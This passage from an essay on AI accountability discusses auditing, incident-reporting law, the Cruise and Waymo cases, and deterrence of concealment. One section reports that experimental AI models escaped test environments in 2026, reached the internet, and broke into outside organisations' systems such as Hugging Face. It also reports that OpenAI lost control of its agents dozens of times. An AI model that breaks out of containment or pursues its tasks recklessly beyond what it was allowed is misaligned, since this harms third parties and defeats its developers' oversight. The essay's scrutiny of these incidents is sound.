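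That works well when the secrets are marginal to the argument, but less well when a company withholds most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did in November. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and find out which evaluators are competent. An overly friendly evaluator is much easier to detect if she has to show how she reached her conclusion. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. A regulator or court could help by reading the full version in confidence, much as EU law lets a court examine a disputed trade secret about a credit score.

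Giving outsiders access also creates another place where information could be stolen. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense. In the second, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it described both incidents as near misses. To limit the damage a leak could do, it divides information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use code names (METR, 2026). Having auditors work on the developer's own equipment, as METR's staff now do at Anthropic, reduces the risk further but makes the auditors more dependent on the developer.

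Cost is a weaker objection for a large developer than for a small business. METR's assessment took roughly 27 person-weeks, which is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. The invented retailer could not afford a similar assessment but does not need one. Its auditor could spend ten hours on the refused claims, which would address one of its most important doubts. An organisation can keep the cost in proportion by deciding which claim would do the most harm if false and paying an outsider to check that one first.

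The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Six people cannot examine everything a leading AI developer does, and if every employer and retailer needed an audit, there would be too few experienced auditors. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Accountancy has dealt with the same problem by training large numbers of people to follow common standards, but AI auditors mostly lack such standards.

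### A standard procedure for auditors

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, have designed a procedure that could help to fill this gap. They use "audit" for a check of a system's results, usually after release, and "assurance" for a broader check that also covers how people built the system and can begin much earlier. An assessor follows four steps:

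1. She finds out who fills each of six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people whom the system affects.
2. She interviews them about every stage of the work, from the reasons for building the system to monitoring after release. She also collects the data, code, models and documents.
3. She rates each part of the work on a four-point scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". She gives separate ratings for how the team worked and for what it produced.
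4. She writes a report with recommendations and an overall grade.

The separate ratings in the third step can show when a good result was due to luck. A team that never asked how staff do a task today would get the lowest rating for its process, even if its system happened to fit the staff's work well.

There are four possible grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system. The second means the system falls short of basic expectations, the third means it meets them but without evidence of best practice, and the fourth means it meets best practice. Including the lowest grade is sensible because a company that withholds records then gets a poor result instead of no result.

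Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems. One was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private company, which had already stopped using it. The researchers interviewed four employees there, found gaps in the interview questions and revised them. The other was a tool to help allocate housing assistance, which a public agency was testing. They interviewed seven people at the agency. Six experts in auditing and related work also gave their opinions. Kim and colleagues report early evidence that the procedure is usable in different organisations and can identify problems specific to each system.

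This is more testing than most such tools receive. Kim and colleagues cite research in which about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective. But Kim and colleagues applied their own procedure, and the experts judged it after a ten-minute presentation. Nobody has yet shown that systems improve when organisations follow the procedure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this would take a study of several years.

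The interviews about the two systems also included nobody from the sixth role, the people the systems affect. For the housing tool, these would have been people who needed somewhere to live. An assessor following the procedure at the invented retailer should insist on speaking to customers whose claims the assistant had refused, and should choose them from the records herself so that the retailer cannot send her only those who later got their money.

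## What does an organisation owe after its system causes harm?

Outside checks will not catch every fault. An organisation whose AI system has hurt someone may have to pay compensation. It should also report the incident to an authority that can act on it, disclose everything relevant, repair the fault, prove that the repair works, and accept the consequences.

### Three sets of reporting rules

In the United States, an NHTSA order requires named companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. NHTSA issued the current version in April 2025, according to the Department of Transportation. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems of every kind. California's SB 53 covers "frontier" models, those trained with the most computing power.

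| | NHTSA's order | Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Manufacturers and operators that the order names | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models |
| Main triggers | A crash on a public road, with the system on in the last 30 seconds, that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Death or injury after someone steals or alters a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade safeguards |
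| Deadline | 5 days | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | NHTSA | The market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public safety authority if the danger is imminent |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 16 June 2025 in its current form | No practical effect before 2 December 2027, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules | In force since 1 January 2026 |

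NHTSA's order also requires companies to report less serious crashes of driverless cars once a month. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, was glad that the government had kept the order but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about companies that fail to report. In 2026 NHTSA applied for approval to collect the reports for three more years.

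Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report as soon as it finds that its system probably contributed to the harm, so 15 days is only the outer limit. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Until it has told the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could make the cause harder to find. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty, which already applies, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

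SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law firm O'Melveny says large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

None of these rules covers the invented refund assistant's ordinary mistakes. But if it showed a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer would normally have 72 hours under the GDPR to tell the data protection authority. If the disclosure put the customer at high risk, for example because the stranger was a violent former partner, the retailer would also have to warn her.

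### Warnings that fall below the threshold

Most of these triggers depend on harm, so a company may not have to report an event that could easily have caused harm. For example, NHTSA's order does not require a report when a driverless car passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child, because there was no crash.

SB 53 had the same gap. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got out of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had opposed the law before the incident. In September the governor ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years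 earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

With a lower threshold, an agency might receive thousands of trivial reports and overlook an important one. The invented assistant wrongly refuses about 200 of 10,000 valid claims in an ordinary month, and the CMA would learn little from 200 separate reports. But in March the number rose to 500. A rule that required a report whenever the error rate doubled would have brought that fault to the CMA's attention without requiring reports in ordinary months.

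### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. It was supposed to pull over after a side impact, and its software had misclassified the collision as one, so the taxi set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

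Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next afternoon. Cruise's staff planned to show regulators a video of the whole event without describing what happened. In some meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the regulators from seeing the video clearly or in full, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. The DMV says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA.

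The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars in California. Cruise's financial penalties came later:

- The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi services, fined it $112,500.
- NHTSA imposed a penalty of $1.5 million for the incomplete reports.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a fine of $500,000 and Cruise's admission that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. In return, they agreed to drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms for three years.

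Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise's leaders set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise's later admission to the prosecutors is more damaging. Even if Quinn Emanuel's account is right, showing a video was a poor way to disclose the most serious fact, because Cruise could not be sure that anyone had noticed it.

The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing permission to operate in California hurt the company far more. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, although it also cited growing competition and the cost of expanding.

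The missing 20 feet also mattered for safety. Cruise's software alone had caused the dragging, after a human driver caused the first collision. When Cruise recalled the software, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver, so regulators could not have expected to discover the fault from crash rates and needed a full account of this crash.

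The invented retailer should therefore put the worst fact it knows in the first paragraph of any incident report. It can attach the logs as evidence, but it should not expect the reader to find the problem in them.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An update in August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After the update, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off.

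Waymo found the first known case on 22 September, through its own monitoring. In October its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and wrote a fix, which the company installed on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and said that no collisions had resulted.

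Waymo could explain this failure in some detail, even though its cars rely on learned software, but explaining the cause does not prove that the repair works. The company wrote that it had successfully validated the fix but did not give the results. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo also believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA about five more incidents in November and wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at the start and end of the day. Waymo was still installing the fix for much of that month, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet.

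That excuse does not cover what happened afterwards. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had solved the problem. Most of the incidents it had counted came after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin district had recorded 19 violations in all, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six.

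Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) stresses that a query is not a finding. NHTSA has yet to decide whether the fix was adequate or what caused the later incidents.

The fix may have partly worked even if most of the incidents happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period since then includes about nine months of school. For example, if there had been 10 incidents before the fix and 15 after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to about 1.7. Outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates because NHTSA has not published its total.

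Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds. A car receives a citation only if a police officer or a camera catches it, and the first case Waymo found in 2025 did not lead to one. Schools were closed for much of the summer. Waymo could answer better by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have met since March and how many they passed illegally. If human drivers illegally passed one stopped bus in 200 (an invented figure), Waymo would need about 600 consecutive encounters without a violation to show that its cars did better.

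### Why a good average is not an answer

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" (Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). Waymo's overall crash record is strong evidence that its service should stay on the road, but it does not resolve the complaint about stopped school buses. The law requires drivers to stop for every one, however carefully they drive elsewhere. The overall crash rate may also hide the danger, because cars meet stopped school buses on a tiny share of their miles and could illegally pass many of them before the rate changed.

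A repeated failure is also worse than the same number of unrelated mistakes. After the first few cases, the company knows what can go wrong and can prevent it, for example by keeping its cars away from certain streets while the buses run. If it carries on and the failures continue, it has to justify that decision as well as the original fault.

When an organisation says it has repaired a system, it has to test that statement like any other it makes about the system. Suppose the invented retailer's engineers think they have fixed the March fault, which raised wrong refusals from 2% to 5%. Before looking at any results, the retailer decides to check 500 new valid claims and accept the repair only if the assistant wrongly refuses 16 or fewer. The repair has about a 97% chance of passing if the rate is back to 2%, and less than a 5% chance if it is still 5%.

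The retailer should also use its logs to find the customers whose valid claims the assistant refused in March, and pay them without waiting for them to complain.

### AI models that broke out of tests

In summer 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests of how well the models could attack computer networks. The International Bar Association's *AI accountability* names Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. The outside organisations had not agreed to take part.

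Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it explained that it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models' behaviour, which it judged to be misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

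This was a fairly demanding account for a company to give of itself. Blaming an accidental connection to the internet would have been easier and would have required no change to the models. But Anthropic held the records and chose what to publish, so outsiders could not fully check its conclusion.

American authorities concentrated on OpenAI at first. On 3 August the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about the Hugging Face incident. According to the Iowa Attorney General, they asked OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of test involved until it could show that it had control. The last request puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, which could meet it with evidence about how it isolates and monitors its tests.

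CBS News reported that in October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover these tests, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. If they are right, an unreleased model could break into a real company's network and still fall outside the Act. Other laws, including those on computer crime and data protection, could still apply.

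California sued OpenAI on 16 November (ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, but the state accuses the company of refusing to give details of all these events. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

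### How a court can test a safety claim

On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI separately under their consumer protection laws. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) lists them as Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. They allege that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that it tests ChatGPT adequately for safety. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also said it had found nothing close to the July incident in its review of misaligned models.

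The states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want the courts to restrict work on self-improving models unless someone can demonstrate that those models share human values. Florida had sued in June, naming both Altman and OpenAI. One of the orders it seeks would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (EPIC, an American privacy organisation).

American consumer law generally treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects their choices. The FTC also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. The authorities usually do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

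In 2025, the FTC brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool as 98% accurate at detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC, independent tests found that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. The FTC only had to compare the advertised figure with the measured one, without explaining the tool's mistakes.

Claims about safety are often vague. If a company writes that it "cares about safety", a court has little to compare with the facts. But if it writes "We monitor all our tests", a court can ask for the monitoring records, find out who received the alerts and see what they did. California says that OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments. If OpenAI learned of a two-and-a-half-day attack from the victim, that is strong evidence that its monitoring was not robust. It does not prove that the promise was false when OpenAI made it.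 Internal messages showing that staff already knew about gaps in the monitoring would be better evidence of that.

The eight states' claim about "adequate" testing is harder to judge, because the court must first decide what adequate means. The court could look at which dangers OpenAI tested for, what the results were before release, and whether the company's public statements matched those results.

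A claim can also become misleading after a company publishes it. Suppose the invented retailer put "fewer mistakes than our staff" on its website after its first tests. Those tests supported the claim, but the auditor's recheck then found that the assistant made no fewer mistakes than staff. The retailer can no longer rely on the first tests to justify keeping the claim on its website. Somebody at the company should therefore check its public claims whenever the evidence changes.

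Companies could respond to lawsuits like these by publishing less. SB 53 limits this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and describe their risk assessments. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the idea behind the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check them. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs to strengthen those checks and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

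### Do penalties discourage honest reports?

California's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own admission about the 80 incidents. Lawyers at other AI companies may conclude that they should define "loss of control" narrowly or avoid counting such events. Anthropic published a critical account of its own models and still received a subpoena. Companies have less reason to disclose problems if they are treated the same as companies that stay silent.

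A simple calculation shows when hiding an incident pays. Suppose an honest report would cost a company *c* in fines, lawsuits and lost business. If the company hides the incident, there is a probability *q* that someone discovers it, and the company then pays *c* plus an extra penalty *k* for hiding it. Reporting is cheaper if

*c* < *q* × (*c* + *k*), which means *k* > *c* × (1 − *q*)/*q*.

If an honest report would cost a company $10 million and the chance of discovery is 20%, the extra penalty for concealment has to exceed $40 million to deter it. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the extra penalty only has to exceed $10 million. Cruise's fines of $2.1 million would deter few large companies on their own, but a company that also expects to lose its permits has much more reason to report.

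Authorities can therefore encourage reporting by punishing concealment more heavily, making discovery more likely or reducing the penalties for people who report honestly. American aviation has used the third method since 1976. Pilots and other staff can report safety problems to a confidential system run by NASA. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will generally not fine them or suspend their licence for it. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Aviation authorities learn from these reports about many near misses that would not appear in crash reports.

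A similar system would suit AI incidents that have not hurt anyone, such as a model that escapes a test environment but does not enter any outside system. It would be much harder to defend for an incident with victims. Hugging Face should not lose a claim for damages because OpenAI reported the attack promptly. A fair rule might prevent a regulator from using the report itself to impose a fine, but leave the logs and other evidence available to victims and the courts. It should also withdraw the protection from a company that leaves an important fact out of its report, as Cruise did.

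SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised annual reports from January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. This confidentiality may reassure companies that worry about publicity or competitors, but it doesn't give them immunity from legal action by the state.

Employees can make concealment riskier, because a company that hides an incident has to rely on everyone who knows about it to stay silent. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic risks, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators narrowed this protection late in the legislative process. It mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who notices strange network traffic during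 a test may not qualify, even though she could be the first to see that something has gone wrong.

The invented retailer can follow the same principles without waiting for a law. It could promise not to discipline a refund reviewer who reports her own honest mistake within a week, but to discipline anyone who deletes a conversation to hide a mistake. The customer would get her money in either case.
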